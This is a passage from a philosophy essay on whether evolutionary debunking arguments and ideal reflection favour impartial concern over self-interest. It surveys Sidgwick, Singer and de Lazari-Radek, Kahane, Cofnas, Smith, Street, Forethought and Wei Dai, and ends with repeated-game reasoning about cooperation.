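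Egoism also passes the first test, at least for Sidgwick, and may do well on the second. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, which reassesses the 2012 paper of the same title, Crisp (2025) observes that an egoist could cite the same religious traditions, since many of them treat some self-love as reasonable or even as a duty. But de Lazari-Radek and Singer thought egoism clearly fails the third test, because evolution would have made us put our own interests first whether or not we ought to. If they are right, only universal benevolence is left, and Sidgwick's conflict disappears.

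They also had to explain how evolved creatures could come to believe something so unhelpful to their reproduction. They answered that our ancestors needed reason to solve problems of survival, and that evolution couldn't easily have given them the useful parts of reason without also giving them the ability to do advanced physics and, perhaps, to grasp moral truths. Hauskeller (2015) describes and criticises this answer in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*.

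### Would evolution have made us egoists?

The biologist J. B. S. Haldane was once asked whether he would lay down his life for his brother. He said no, but he would for two brothers or eight cousins. Full brothers share half their genes on average and first cousins share an eighth, so two brothers or eight cousins carry as many copies of his genes as he does. An egoist who didn't much like his family would not give up his life for either group.

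Crisp therefore argues that egoism is at least as safe from debunking as universal benevolence. We should expect evolution to produce some concern for ourselves and some for our relatives. It wouldn't have selected pure egoism, which exaggerates our concern for ourselves, or pure universal benevolence, which exaggerates our concern for relatives.

Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, concede that evolution wouldn't select egoism as such, but they argue that egoism is closer than impartiality to what it would select. Looking after yourself usually improves your chances of having and raising children, whereas sacrificing for strangers usually reduces them. They expect evolution to produce concern for relatives, partners in cooperation, and members of a group of up to about 200 people, but not for outsiders who will never return the favour. They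 call their argument "persuasive but not decisive".

This dispute matters less for the agent with the coin, which isn't an egoist because it gives the stranger a weight of 0.1. Kahane suggests that debunkers should instead target the more common belief that our own and our family's welfare should come first, though other people's counts too. Evolution explains this belief much better than it explains egoism.

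But even a good evolutionary explanation may not undermine a belief. Evolution presumably helped us see that 7 + 5 = 12, and Crisp points out that we don't doubt our arithmetic for that reason. Singer and de Lazari-Radek answer that a capacity for arithmetic wouldn't have helped our ancestors survive if it had given them wrong answers, whereas false moral principles could have helped them just as much as true ones. That difference seems real. But many people would say it is self-evident that they owe more to their own children. Sidgwick thought it certainly wasn't, and Crisp strongly suspects that the vast majority of rational people would disagree with him. If so, universal benevolence may not pass the second test.

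### What remains after we discount partiality

If a shopper learns that a grocer's scale reads too high, she knows that her apples weigh less than the two kilos it shows, but she needs a second scale to find out how much less. Similarly, an agent that learns that evolution inflated its concern for itself may suspect that 0.9 is too high, if it thinks there is a right answer. But the right answer could be 0.8 or 0.6, so the agent needs independent support for equality to arrive at 0.5.

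Sidgwick thought he had this support, because he found universal benevolence credible before anyone tried to debunk its rival. Singer and de Lazari-Radek also appeal to an argument from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, which resembles Pearce's comparison with pensions: if it doesn't matter *when* a pain occurs, why should it matter *who* has it? Parfit came to think that this argument has some force but isn't decisive, since most of us would find it hard to believe that we have no reason to care more about our own well-being. Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply that they have debunked this intuition.

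Hauskeller doubts that reason provides the independent support. If our belief in universal benevolence is a by-product of an ability that evolved because it was useful, we can explain the belief without assuming that it is true. The idea that reason comes as a package explains how evolved creatures *could* have learned to recognise moral truths, but it doesn't show that they did.

He also points out that debunking affects only the belief that it is objectively right to put oneself first. A man who wants to live can learn that evolution gave him this desire and still sensibly look after himself, as long as he doesn't think it is objectively true that he ought to. The same is true of the agent with the coin if its 0.9 is just a preference.

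Crisp has moved some way towards de Lazari-Radek and Singer since 2012. He imagines a planet whose inhabitants are willing to waste happiness for no reason, and another whose inhabitants give no special weight to their own good. The first group now seems to him more likely to be irrational than the second. He has also become more doubtful that there is a lasting self for an egoist to care about. Comparing the two planets suggests that reason doesn't require us to favour ourselves, but it doesn't show that reason forbids us from doing so. Crisp also thinks that philosophers should suspend judgement on questions like this one when equally capable people disagree with them.

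Universal benevolence may also have grown out of evolved partiality, if evolution made us care about our families and friends and reasoning then extended that concern to everybody. Cofnas repeats Kahane's (2011) example of a man with a compulsion to count every blade of grass in his back garden. Someone tells him that there is nothing special about his garden, so he ought to count all the grass on earth. If he had no good reason to count the grass in his garden, consistency doesn't give him a good reason to count the rest. Similarly, extending our concern to everybody would make it more consistent, but if the original concern had no support except its evolutionary origin, the extended concern has no other support either. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, agrees that benevolence, like self-interest, is open to debunking.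 In some models, natural selection also favours fair division directly.

### Is pain still bad?

In his main objection, Kahane grants everything that de Lazari-Radek and Singer say about the origins of partiality and impartiality. Universal benevolence is the principle that we should treat everyone's good alike, which leaves open the question of what their good consists of. To answer that question, most people would start with the belief that pain is bad, but hardly any belief about value has a more obvious evolutionary explanation. A creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking, to use Street's example, would be unlikely to reproduce. If an evolutionary origin discredits partiality, it should discredit the belief that pain is bad too.

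The debunking argument was supposed to persuade the agent to give its one dose of painkiller to a stranger in much worse pain. But if the agent applies the argument consistently, it also loses its grounds for thinking that anyone's pain matters, and then it has no reason to take the dose or give it away. It can't easily avoid this by counting preferences instead, because Kahane thinks evolution explains our belief in the value of getting what we want almost as well as it explains our belief that pain is bad. The ideas of a good life most likely to survive the debunking argument are ones that evolution would never have encouraged, such as ascetic contemplation or celibate communion with God, and a utilitarianism that maximised those would have little in common with Singer's.

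De Lazari-Radek and Singer anticipated a version of this problem. They replied that if no theory of well-being is immune to debunking, none has an advantage in this respect, and we can choose between them on the other grounds we had before. Kahane answers that this is like the cult's members learning about the brainwashing and then going back to their argument about why their leader is great.

Kahane argues that a defender of partiality could also use several other replies. One is that reason independently confirms that pain is bad, but many people would say it also confirms that they should favour their children. Knut Skarsaune has suggested that if pain really is bad, then evolution led us to a true belief by making us avoid it. Using this as a defence means assuming from the start that pain is bad, and a partialist can likewise assume that we should favour our own. One could also give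 up realism, as Street does, but then evolution no longer discredits partiality either. Singer once told Kahane that he would be inclined to give up realism if he couldn't resist Street's argument. Kahane thinks Singer might then have to give up strict impartiality, or at least an important argument for it, because if moral truth depends on our attitudes, it presumably depends on our partial ones too.

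Another reply is that we know pain is bad because we feel it, so no story about evolution could make us doubt it. Kahane responds that we learn what pain is like by feeling it, but that it is a further claim to say we directly perceive an objective reason to stop it. The reply may be stronger than he allows, because no similar experience obviously supports partiality. When I burn my hand, I feel that the pain is awful, but I don't feel that it is worse than the same burn on somebody else's hand. This argument is close to Nagel's about the two patients, and it may be the best support for impartiality about pain. But it works only if a belief can remain justified despite having an obvious evolutionary explanation, so someone who relies on it can't dismiss partiality just by pointing to evolution.

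### A cultural explanation of universal benevolence

A belief fails the third test if it has *any* plausible explanation that doesn't involve its truth, including a cultural one. Cofnas complains that de Lazari-Radek and Singer barely consider this possibility, and he tries to provide such an explanation.

Cofnas first challenges their evidence that thinkers in many traditions agree. The Golden Rule doesn't mention maximising everyone's good, or animals. Most rabbinic commentators take "neighbour" in Leviticus's command to love one's neighbour to mean a fellow Jew. In ancient China, the Confucian philosopher Mencius called his predecessor Mozi a "beast" for teaching people to care for everyone alike. Cofnas suggests that moral teachers in different places simply noticed that people behave better when they imagine themselves in someone else's position.

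According to Cofnas, Jeremy Bentham was the first to state the full principle, in England in 1780. People tend to be more generous to outsiders when they feel safe and prosperous, and Britain had recently won the Seven Years' War and was growing rich from trade. Cofnas thinks the British came to feel more sympathy for foreigners and animals, although many still accepted slavery and cruelty to animals. Philosophers who wanted consistent opinions had to find a difference that justified the unequal treatment. Bentham rejected the usual religious answer, that humans are spiritually superior to animals. He couldn't appeal to reason either, since a full-grown horse or dog is more rational than a newborn baby. He settled on the capacity to suffer, which we share with animals. On this account, sympathy, security and a wish for consistency produced universal benevolence without anyone needing to perceive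 a moral truth.

Mozi is a problem for this explanation because he taught impartial concern for all people more than two thousand years before Bentham, in a period of growing trade but also of constant war. Cofnas replies that Mozi's argument was religious. Mozi thought that Heaven cares about everyone impartially and that we should do the same. If there is no such Heaven, his support for impartiality isn't much evidence that the principle is true.

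Cofnas calls his account a "how-possibly" explanation, meaning that known causes could have produced the belief, though we can't be sure they did. The account would have fitted a less impartial outcome about as well, since Cofnas uses the same social conditions to explain why John Stuart Mill, Bentham's most influential follower, defended colonial rule over peoples he considered immature. But Cofnas thinks a plausible story is enough, because we shouldn't suppose that strange things such as independent moral facts exist when familiar causes can explain the belief. He draws a comparison with near-death visions of an afterlife. Scientists haven't fully explained these visions, but hallucination is plausible enough that they don't justify believing in an afterlife. The philosopher William FitzPatrick objects that a simpler theory is better only if the world is that simple, which realists deny.

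Cofnas adds that evolutionary explanations of partiality are how-possibly explanations too. If such explanations are enough to discredit a belief, they discredit both partiality and universal benevolence, and if they aren't, they discredit neither. This doesn't seem to follow, because the explanations aren't equally good. It is much easier to see why natural selection would make parents love their children than why winning the Seven Years' War would lead Bentham to care about the welfare of horses. Singer and de Lazari-Radek claim only that universal benevolence is less likely than its rivals to have an explanation that doesn't involve its truth. This weaker claim may well be right, but it only modestly supports giving everyone's interests equal weight.

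### Have societies been discovering equality?

The American philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 2016 that history is evidence for moral realism. Over the last few centuries, societies around the world have become more liberal about slavery, torture, war, executions and votes for women. By "liberal" he means that they recognise people's moral equality, respect individual dignity and oppose needless coercion and violence. Biological evolution is far too slow to explain this trend. Huemer thinks that culture alone doesn't explain it either, because it would take large coincidences for so many different changes to go in the same direction. He explains the trend by proposing that liberal values are correct and that people have gradually recognised this.

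Cofnas offers a different explanation, starting with the fact that most people dislike being pushed around. Among the nomadic foragers anthropologists have studied, the men form coalitions to stop any one man from ordering the others around. Farming later made much larger societies possible, with armies that could keep rulers in power, and those societies destroyed or absorbed their neighbours. But their subjects still resented being exploited and pushed back when they could. They could want better treatment for themselves without discovering that equality was true.

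Successful revolts then encouraged other groups. In 1780, an enslaved woman named Bett heard someone read out the new Massachusetts constitution, which said all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. The men who led the French Revolution were slower to see that their principles applied to anyone else. They banned women's political clubs in 1793, and during the Terror they executed Olympe de Gouges, who had written a declaration of the rights of women. Cofnas asks why people who had really perceived a truth about equality so often failed to apply it beyond their own group.

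Huemer notes that Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today, and attributes this partly to a change in values. Cofnas thinks people always disliked living among murderers but became better at stopping them. The American murder rate has roughly halved since the 1990s, and he doubts that Americans became more opposed to murder over that period. But he thinks living in peace makes people more sensitive to violence and more ready to sympathise with others, which leads them to adopt more liberal values.

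Self-interest explains oppressed groups' demands for equality better than it explains why others granted them. It can't explain growing concern for animals, which can't campaign for themselves, so Cofnas has to appeal to empathy. A realist could answer that empathy is how we perceive that cruelty is wrong. Cofnas replies that kin selection and reciprocal altruism explain empathy, so we have no reason to think it detects moral truths. If he is right, impartial values owe much to evolution after all. He claims to have shown only that the historical trend fits both realism and anti-realism, not that realism is false. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster goes further and thinks it is partly an accident that the values now spreading around the world are liberal.

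Neither Huemer's explanation nor Cofnas's requires people to have learned where their preferences came from. And societies have been moving toward equality mostly among their own members. The United States spends less than 1% of its federal budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey of likely American voters that Cofnas cites, 57% thought the government spent too much on it and only 6% thought too little.

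## Would agents who reflect for long enough agree?

Huemer and Cofnas argue about societies that have had a few centuries to think about equality, with interruptions from wars and revolts. An agent that had unlimited time to think, knew every relevant fact and made no errors of reasoning would presumably reach a reflective equilibrium, but another such agent with different starting values might reach a different one.

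Newsome's prediction is therefore correct only if agents that start with different values converge on the same values after reflection, and those values are egalitarian. If every agent ended up caring only about its own pleasure, they would have converged, but on egoism.

### Desires that every rational agent would share

The philosopher Michael Smith defended convergence in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He asked how anyone can criticise a desire, given that desires are neither true nor false. His *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) describes the kinds of criticism he had in mind. A person may be wrong about how to get what they want, or may act on a weaker desire instead of a stronger one. They may fail to want something that would appeal to them if they imagined it vividly. Or their desires may be a collection of special cases that a more general and unified set could replace.

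Two people with well-informed and coherent desires may still want very different things simply because they started out wanting different things. Smith called such desires arbitrary and thought they couldn't give anyone a reason to act. He therefore added the further test that a desire gives someone a reason only if every rational agent would share it after correcting their own desires to meet all the other criticisms.

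Smith meant every *possible* rational agent. If everyone alive happened to want only that the world contain as much pleasure as possible, they would all agree, but he would still call their desire arbitrary because they could all have wanted something else.

Smith's argument is a careful version of the move from contingency (step 2) to the absence of reasons (step 3). He thinks that a desire's contingency counts against it. But this objection doesn't apply to a desire that every possible agent would come to have, whatever they wanted at the start, because such a desire doesn't depend on anyone's particular history.

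*Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel 1999) examines what this agreement would amount to. Smith sought the kind of agreement you and I have when we each want the larger slice of cake for ourselves, even though we then want different outcomes. Sobel points out that rational agents who each wanted only their own pleasure would agree in this way, as would agents who each gave themselves a weight of 0.9. But Smith also expected rational agents to share desires that people flourish, or that everyone receive equal concern and respect.

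Nobody expects all rational agents to prefer beer to wine, so Smith counted tastes as part of a person's circumstances. He likes beer, but he agrees that if he liked wine, he would have a reason to visit a bar that served good wine. Sobel replies that people don't treat all their preferences this way, and he borrows the philosopher Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard's dislike of spinach was a taste, because he was willing to eat it if he came to like it. His opposition to cruelty was an ideal, because he wanted not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy it. For full convergence, rational agents would have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then agree in their ideals. People disagree even about whether dressing fashionably is a taste or an ideal, since some want to do it only while they care about fashion and others want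 to keep doing it even if they stop caring.

The agent with the coin also has to decide whether to treat its 0.9 weight as a taste or hold equal weight as an ideal. If it treats the weight as a taste, it will be content to act on 0.9, while accepting that it would have wanted to act on 0.1 if the coin had landed tails. If it holds equal weight as an ideal, it will want to use 0.5 however the coin landed. Thinking about the coin may lead the agent to consider this choice, but doesn't determine which view it should take.

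Smith's evidence for convergence was mostly historical. He observed that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that it has helped to end disputes that once looked as hopeless as today's. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. Sobel answers that much of the argument behind past agreement was bad. People got facts and logic wrong, addressed listeners who were in no position to object, or relied on a moral vocabulary that their listeners already shared. Much of it also appealed to religious authority, which Smith didn't expect ideal reasoners to do. To support Smith's claim, we would need cases in which very different cultures came to agree because the arguments were good.

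Sobel also doubts that reasons require convergence. If rational agents did not converge, Smith would have to accept the implausible conclusion that nobody has any reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream they like over one that disgusts them.

### Two philosophers and a tyrant

Smith now thinks his attempt to show that rational agents would converge failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who are thinly disguised versions of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each studies the other's premises, finds what seem to be good grounds for rejecting them, and reaches a reflective equilibrium. Shinger ends up as a utilitarian and Shcanlon as a contractualist, who thinks roughly that we should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject.

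Smith can't say which reasoner started from bad premises without already knowing what is worth wanting, and he was relying on the convergence of ideal reasoners to establish that. In 1994, he said that reasoners who go wrong are guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't identify either fault without assuming which conclusions were correct.

Shinger and Shcanlon might at least agree that everyone matters equally, since utilitarians and contractualists both start from some idea of equal standing. Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose values are bizarre but perfectly consistent, and who wouldn't agree even about that.

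*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, discusses a character of Parfit's who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. The paper considers one interpretation, in which his preferences change at midnight and he then regrets what he arranged. As Street noticed, his earlier and later selves would be in conflict. Because he has that conflict to resolve, a demand for consistency over time might have some effect on him.

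Reflection would have no effect on Street's ideally coherent Caligula, a character she took from Gibbard, who wants above all to make other people suffer. He knows exactly how much his victims suffer, and he is good at choosing the means. When he imagines their pain vividly, he looks forward to it more. His principle that more suffering is better is as general as the principle that less is better. If asked whether he would like to be tortured himself, he can consistently answer either that he only wants *others* to suffer, just as an egoist only wants his own pleasure, or that he would welcome the torture.

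Coherence can't distinguish him from a kind person. A benevolent and perfectly coherent person might score a stranger's agony at −10, an ordinary afternoon for the stranger at 0 and the stranger's happiness at 10. Multiplying every score by −1 puts agony at the top and happiness at the bottom, but the new ranking is as free of circles as the old one. Someone with the reversed ranking would therefore pass any purely formal test of consistency that the benevolent person passes.

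Learning where his taste for torture came from needn't change him either. Philo of Alexandria, who met the real Caligula, wrote that the emperor turned cruel after a serious illness. Suppose the coherent Caligula learns that he, too, would have been mild if he hadn't fallen ill. His taste for torture is therefore contingent, but he doesn't mind having contingent tastes, and he may think he was lucky to fall ill.

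Cruel people in real life rarely have such consistent desires. A man who enjoys humiliating his employees may also want his daughter to admire him. If he realises that he picked up the habit from a father he despised, these desires may come into conflict, and he may well change. Street defines her Caligula as having no such conflict. On her view, an agent's reasons depend on its own attitudes, so she accepts that he would have reason to torture people, though the rest of us would still have excellent reasons to stop him.

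### What an ideal agent would have to want

Smith has a new argument that starts from what an agent is, rather than from comparing people's moral opinions. Some kinds of thing come with a standard for judging their members. A good parasite, for example, succeeds in living off its host. An agent forms beliefs about the world and acts on them to satisfy its desires. A better agent does this more reliably, and would still do it in different circumstances.

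In a 2018 lecture, *Are There Reasons to Act Morally?*, Smith argues that morality follows from this standard. Someone who wants to believe that grass is red can't both satisfy this desire and know what the world is like, since grass is green. An ideal agent would avoid the conflict by having a stronger desire not to interfere with its own knowledge. It could also act today in ways that ruin its plans for next year, so it must want to protect its future abilities too.

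Other people can also ruin its plans. They might happen to leave it alone, or it might be strong enough to dominate them, but its success would then depend on luck or strength. It would be much safer if everyone around it had reason to help it and not to interfere, and had enough self-control to act on that reason even when they didn't feel like it. Smith thinks the same standard applies to every agent, and concludes that all ideal agents must want to help every agent and not to interfere with any. In practice, he thinks this requires us to support a society in which everyone has basic education, healthcare and equality of opportunity, and is free to live as they like so long as they leave others the same freedom.

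If Smith is right, Caligula is defective as an agent, even though his values are coherent. But Caligula's plans are secure because other people restrain themselves, and restraining himself would not make them more so. He would be very safe as the only torturer among considerate people. Smith rules this out by saying that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, which seems to put much of the conclusion into the definition of "ideal". Caligula might also not care about being a good agent. Smith could reply that nobody who acts can ignore the standard for satisfying desires. That seems fair, but Caligula already meets that standard when he satisfies his own desires.

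Even if the argument worked, it would not establish equal weight. Smith's ideal agent has strong desires to help and not to interfere, but it has to balance these and all its other desires. Smith's *The Ethics of Agency* (2025) likewise arrives at two moral principles that people need to weigh against each other. An agent could ensure that a stranger had food, schooling and freedom, and still give itself a weight of 0.9 when deciding how to spend a spare afternoon. Shinger and Shcanlon could also disagree again, this time about how much help justifies how much interference.

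### Agents that rewrite their own values

Street's Caligula has finished reflecting, and his values no longer change. Michele Campolo's *Free agents* (2023) describes an agent whose values change as it learns. The essay sketches a design for an AI that would form its own moral views instead of following its designer's.

The agent has a map of the situations it could bring about, with a number attached to each, and it tends to move towards situations with higher numbers. Its designer sets the initial numbers, much as evolution set ours by making some experiences pleasant and others painful. The agent also learns to reason by trying out mental steps in a private workspace, as people do when they picture an object or do a sum in their heads. Its reasoning can then change the numbers, as when a believer loses their faith and stops valuing prayer.

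Campolo's suggestion for getting an AI to think about ethics is close to Newsome's hunch. He would tell the AI about its design, hoping it would notice that a different design or different training would have made it act differently. Then he would ask it which outcomes are better than others, and why. He thinks something similar happens to people when they realise they could pursue different goals and begin to wonder which are worth having.

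He doesn't think intelligence guarantees good values, since many clever people have done terrible things. But he also thinks it is misleading to call the values of intelligent agents completely arbitrary. He imagines a robot that has been through an ordinary school and whose brain works much like a human one, with pleasure, pain and empathy. Nobody would expect this robot to care only about cuddling elephants, and an engineer would have to override most of its brain to make it do so.

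However, the robot starts out very much like us. One commenter on the essay thought that the initial numbers were central and that Campolo paid them too little attention. Any two people have a lot in common that an alien or an AI might lack, and even some people lack part of it. The commenter had heard of attempts to teach sociopaths to care about others, which only made them better at manipulating people. He doubted that a society made up only of intelligent sociopaths would become more liberal over time. Campolo answered that he expected some convergence but didn't know how much, or from which starting points. He thought it would take experiments to find out how much the initial numbers matter.

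The way an agent reasons also matters, as a toy calculation shows. Suppose two agents give themselves weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each revises its weight in rounds of thought about the role of chance in its life. If each round halves the weight's distance from 0.5, then 0.6 falls to 0.55 and 0.525, while 0.4 rises to 0.45 and 0.475, so both agents approach equality. Suppose instead that the agents dislike compromise and use each round to work out what they really care about, which doubles the distance from 0.5 until the weight reaches 0 or 1. Then 0.6 becomes 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1, while 0.4 becomes 0.3, 0.1 and finally 0. One agent ends up a complete egoist and the other a complete altruist, although they started close together and reasoned in the same way.

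### Walking away from a common starting point

People differ from one another much less than possible minds do, so someone who doesn't believe in moral truths could still expect people to converge. We have similar brains and needs, and we can learn from each other. Many disputes that look moral are partly about facts, and more knowledge could resolve that part. People with different ultimate aims may also settle on similar rules, such as a ban on theft, because almost any project goes better if nobody steals your tools.

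Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) mostly rejects this kind of optimism. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how advanced AI might affect the long-term future. The essay asks whether most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and then want to bring it about.

People today agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things are useful for almost any purpose, so the agreement may not last once everyone has plenty of them. For example, someone who thinks a good life consists of pleasure and someone who thinks it consists of getting what one wants will both support hospitals. With very powerful technology, the first might aim for uniform bliss in which people hardly want anything, and the second might consider that a disaster.

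People also agree because disagreeing can harm them. Mormons practised polygamy in the nineteenth century, and the American government put heavy pressure on them to stop. In 1890, the president of their church said he had received a revelation that they should stop, and most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

Above all, according to Forethought, people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who leave the same spot and each walk ten metres will still be near each other, but this doesn't show that they will be close after a hundred miles. If their directions differ by five degrees, they will be less than a metre apart after ten metres and almost nine miles apart after a hundred miles. Forethought pictures moral reflection as at least partly a random walk, in which people's views drift further apart the longer they think.

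The picture explains why present agreement is weak evidence, but it doesn't show that people will drift apart. Walkers on a plain will separate, though they will meet if they all keep going downhill into the same valley, whichever way they set out. Similarly, whether people end up agreeing depends on whether moral reflection moves them towards the same values. The trend towards liberal values that Huemer describes looks like evidence that it does, and Campolo cites it as a sign that moral progress has been far from a random walk.

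Forethought doubts that we can project this trend into the future. Our values came out of the same history, so history would seem to have been heading towards them whatever they were. The trend may also have been an accident, and modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first. Or liberal societies may simply have done better economically, an advantage they might lose once machines do most of the work. Trade and the fear of war may also have made it convenient for countries to think alike. None of these explanations gives much reason to expect the trend to continue towards a moral truth.

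Oppressed groups helped to change other people's minds by speaking up for themselves, but this source of progress could run out. Chickens can't speak up for themselves, and people slaughter around 200 million of them a day. Future engineers might also build digital minds that never complain about how people treat them. Anyone who hopes that reflection leads to equal concern for everyone has to explain how reflection would extend that concern to those who can't demand it.

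### If there is a moral truth, and if there isn't

Forethought's main argument is that we shouldn't expect convergence whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, careful thinkers are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs, but the moral truth could be very strange, and people might not want to act on it.

Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong without being at all motivated to avoid it. Forethought thinks there is a problem either way. If moral beliefs motivate people, then people who like their lives as they are have a reason not to find out what morality requires, as some of us avoid lectures about giving to charity. If moral beliefs don't have to motivate anyone, people may learn the truth and carry on as before, like those who agree that they should give to charity but never do.

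Forethought gives the example of someone who wants to buy their partner a birthday present, but suspects that after countless years of reflection they could no longer justify giving their partner's interests any special importance. Most people in this position probably wouldn't spend the money as their reflective self recommends, and many would find that future self rather alien. So Newsome could be right about where reflection leads but wrong that knowing this would make people more egalitarian.

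If moral realism is false, morality may be much closer to what people already want. A view like Street's, which ties a person's reasons to their own reflective equilibrium, makes it easier to see why people would act on the result of their reflection, but harder to see why they would all reach the same result. Forethought argues that ethics has many "free parameters", meaning details that facts and logic leave open. Two people who become classical utilitarians, and so measure well-being by happiness, may still disagree about which experiences are the happiest or which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They might therefore want to fill the universe with very different things.

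This is a strong argument against agreement on everything, but Newsome's prediction doesn't require that. These two utilitarians disagree about the best future but agree that everyone's happiness counts equally. People might converge on equal weight while differing about almost everything else. But without moral truths, the weight one gives oneself looks like another free parameter, and the toy agents settled on 0, 0.5 or 1 depending on how they reasoned.

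### Choosing how to reflect

An anti-realist who defines good values as the result of ideal reflection has to say what makes that reflection ideal. Forethought finds free parameters here too. People have to decide how much weight to give their first intuitions and how much to give simplicity, which arguments should persuade them, and how far from their present values they are willing to go.

Even if the toy agents knew every fact about the coin, the stranger and their own brains, they would still have to choose between halving the distance from 0.5 and doubling it. Someone could insist that halving is the objectively correct method. Forethought replies that this is hard to reconcile with anti-realism, since people who are suspicious of objective values have little reason to follow an objective method for finding them.

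The agent could use whichever method it already prefers, but it may be as unsure about its methods as it is about its values. Asking which method it would prefer after reflecting doesn't help, because it has to reflect by some method to find out, and it will then approve of the method it used. If it repeatedly halves its distance from 0.5, it will end up near 0.5 and be glad that the method cured its selfishness, but if it starts from 0.6 and repeatedly doubles the distance, it will end up at 1 and be glad that the method cured its sentimentality.

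Some people nevertheless expect most sensible methods of reflection to reach roughly the same conclusions. Forethought found that a surprising number of its early readers thought even a global dictator would probably bring about a very good future, because under the right conditions the dictator would work out what is good and come to want it. On this view, human values converge under reflection, so it matters little who does the reflecting.

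A defender of this view can admit that people will never agree about ice cream, let everyone choose their own flavour, and still hope for agreement on things that matter, such as slavery. They can also say that some of the deepest disagreements depend on facts. A devout Catholic and an atheist utilitarian want very different worlds, but the Catholic's hopes depend on beliefs about God, which the Catholic might give up after enough reflection if they are false.

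The usual objection is that no neutral procedure exists for finding the values that reflection would converge on. Someone has to decide whose reflection counts, how to combine the results if they differ, and when a change of mind is insight rather than brainwashing. If a committee asks every human being to reflect and then gives each of them one vote, an egalitarian result may come from the equal votes rather than from the reflection. An egalitarian result would be more impressive from a dictator who reflected alone, because his procedure would not have assumed equality, but it is also harder to count on.

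Reflection can still be informative without a perfectly neutral procedure. If a person's values were much the same under many different methods, including some they disliked, they could reasonably take the result seriously. An agent that repeatedly reached values near 0.5 by unrelated methods would have better evidence about its own values than one that reached them only by halving. Nobody has tried this on people for anything like long enough to know what would happen.

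### From most minds to none

Wei Dai, in *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, lists six views about what reflection could discover. Dai, a computer engineer, isn't confident about any of them. They run from nearly universal agreement to no agreement at all:

| What there is to discover | Who ends up agreeing |
|---|---|
| 1. Facts about what everyone should prefer, which advanced species tend to discover and act on | Most intelligent beings |
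| 2. Facts about what everyone should value, which motivate only part of each mind | Most intelligent beings, about some of their values |
| 3. No such facts, but a correct way to turn emotions and drives into preferences | Perhaps no two people, though each has a correct answer |
| 4. No correct way, but each person's reflection settles down | Each person with themselves |
| 5. No correct way, and reflection doesn't settle down | Not even one person on two different days |
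| 6. No facts even about what is rational | No one, and there is no agreed standard of consistency either |

Newsome's hunch fits best with alternatives 1 and 2. Under alternative 2, the agent with the coin might compromise between a moral part that favours 0.5 and a selfish part that favours 0.9, and end up at 0.7. Street's Caligula is a counterexample to the claim that *every* coherent agent would agree, which Smith's original argument needed. But he isn't a counterexample to alternative 1, because Dai's claim is about most intelligent beings and allows for the occasional paperclip maximiser.

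Alternative 5 is like the case of the toy agents that double their distance from 0.5. Dai suggests that the outcome of a person's reflection might depend on the order in which they met the arguments, or on whether they had a cup of coffee first. If coffee moved an agent's starting weight from 0.49 to 0.51, repeated doubling would make the agent a complete egoist instead of a complete altruist.

One reader of Dai's list suggested that most humans would come to hold similar values, while intelligent beings in general would not. Dai saw this as a special case of alternatives 4 and 5. This outcome fits what Campolo's critic said about how much any two people have in common, and it would be enough for an egalitarian who only hoped to persuade other people. But Forethought's walkers also start from the same spot, so a shared human nature doesn't guarantee that people's values will stay similar.

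Dai's list covers only what agents would value for its own sake. He deliberately leaves out agreements they might reach by bargaining. Two agents that never came to share any values could still decide to treat each other as equals if each expected to get more of what it wanted that way.

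## Does dealing with other agents make equal treatment the best policy?

Newsome hoped that repeated dealings would lead social animals to cooperate, and perhaps to become altruists. This conflates three claims. The first is that selfish agents do better by treating others fairly. The second is that evolution or learning tends to produce agents who value fairness for its own sake. The third is that finding out either of these is true gives an agent a reason to be fair.

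A shopkeeper may give the right change only because he wants his customers to come back, so his honesty is useful to him whether or not he values it. A tourist may hand in a lost wallet in a city she will never visit again because she values honesty even when it doesn't benefit her. Neither example shows whether someone unlike them has a reason to be honest.

### Playing the same game again

In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 units each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A selfish agent who will never meet the other again should defect, since that earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects.

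Now suppose that after every round there is a 90% chance of another, so that the agents can expect ten rounds on average. Each cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. An agent who keeps cooperating can expect 3 × 10 = 30 units. An agent who defects at once gets 5, and then 1 in each of about nine more rounds, for a total of 14. Both should therefore cooperate, even if neither cares about the other. (With these payoffs, defecting pays if the chance of another round is below 50%.)

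This is a good reason for selfish agents to cooperate, but not necessarily as equals. Suppose one agent announces that she will cooperate in odd-numbered rounds and defect in even-numbered ones, and that she will defect forever if her partner ever defects. If he always cooperates, she averages about 4 units a round and he averages about 1.5. He would get only 1 a round once they were both defecting, so with a 90% chance of another round he does better to accept.

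Repeated dealings can support equal treatment, but also many unequal arrangements. This follows from a result in game theory called the folk theorem. *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* (Ślepowroński, 2025) gives the version that Binmore, a British economist, relies on. If two players play a game repeatedly, they can sustain something close to any efficient outcome they might agree to in a single game. They need no one to enforce it, because neither gains by departing from it alone.

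### What each side can fall back on

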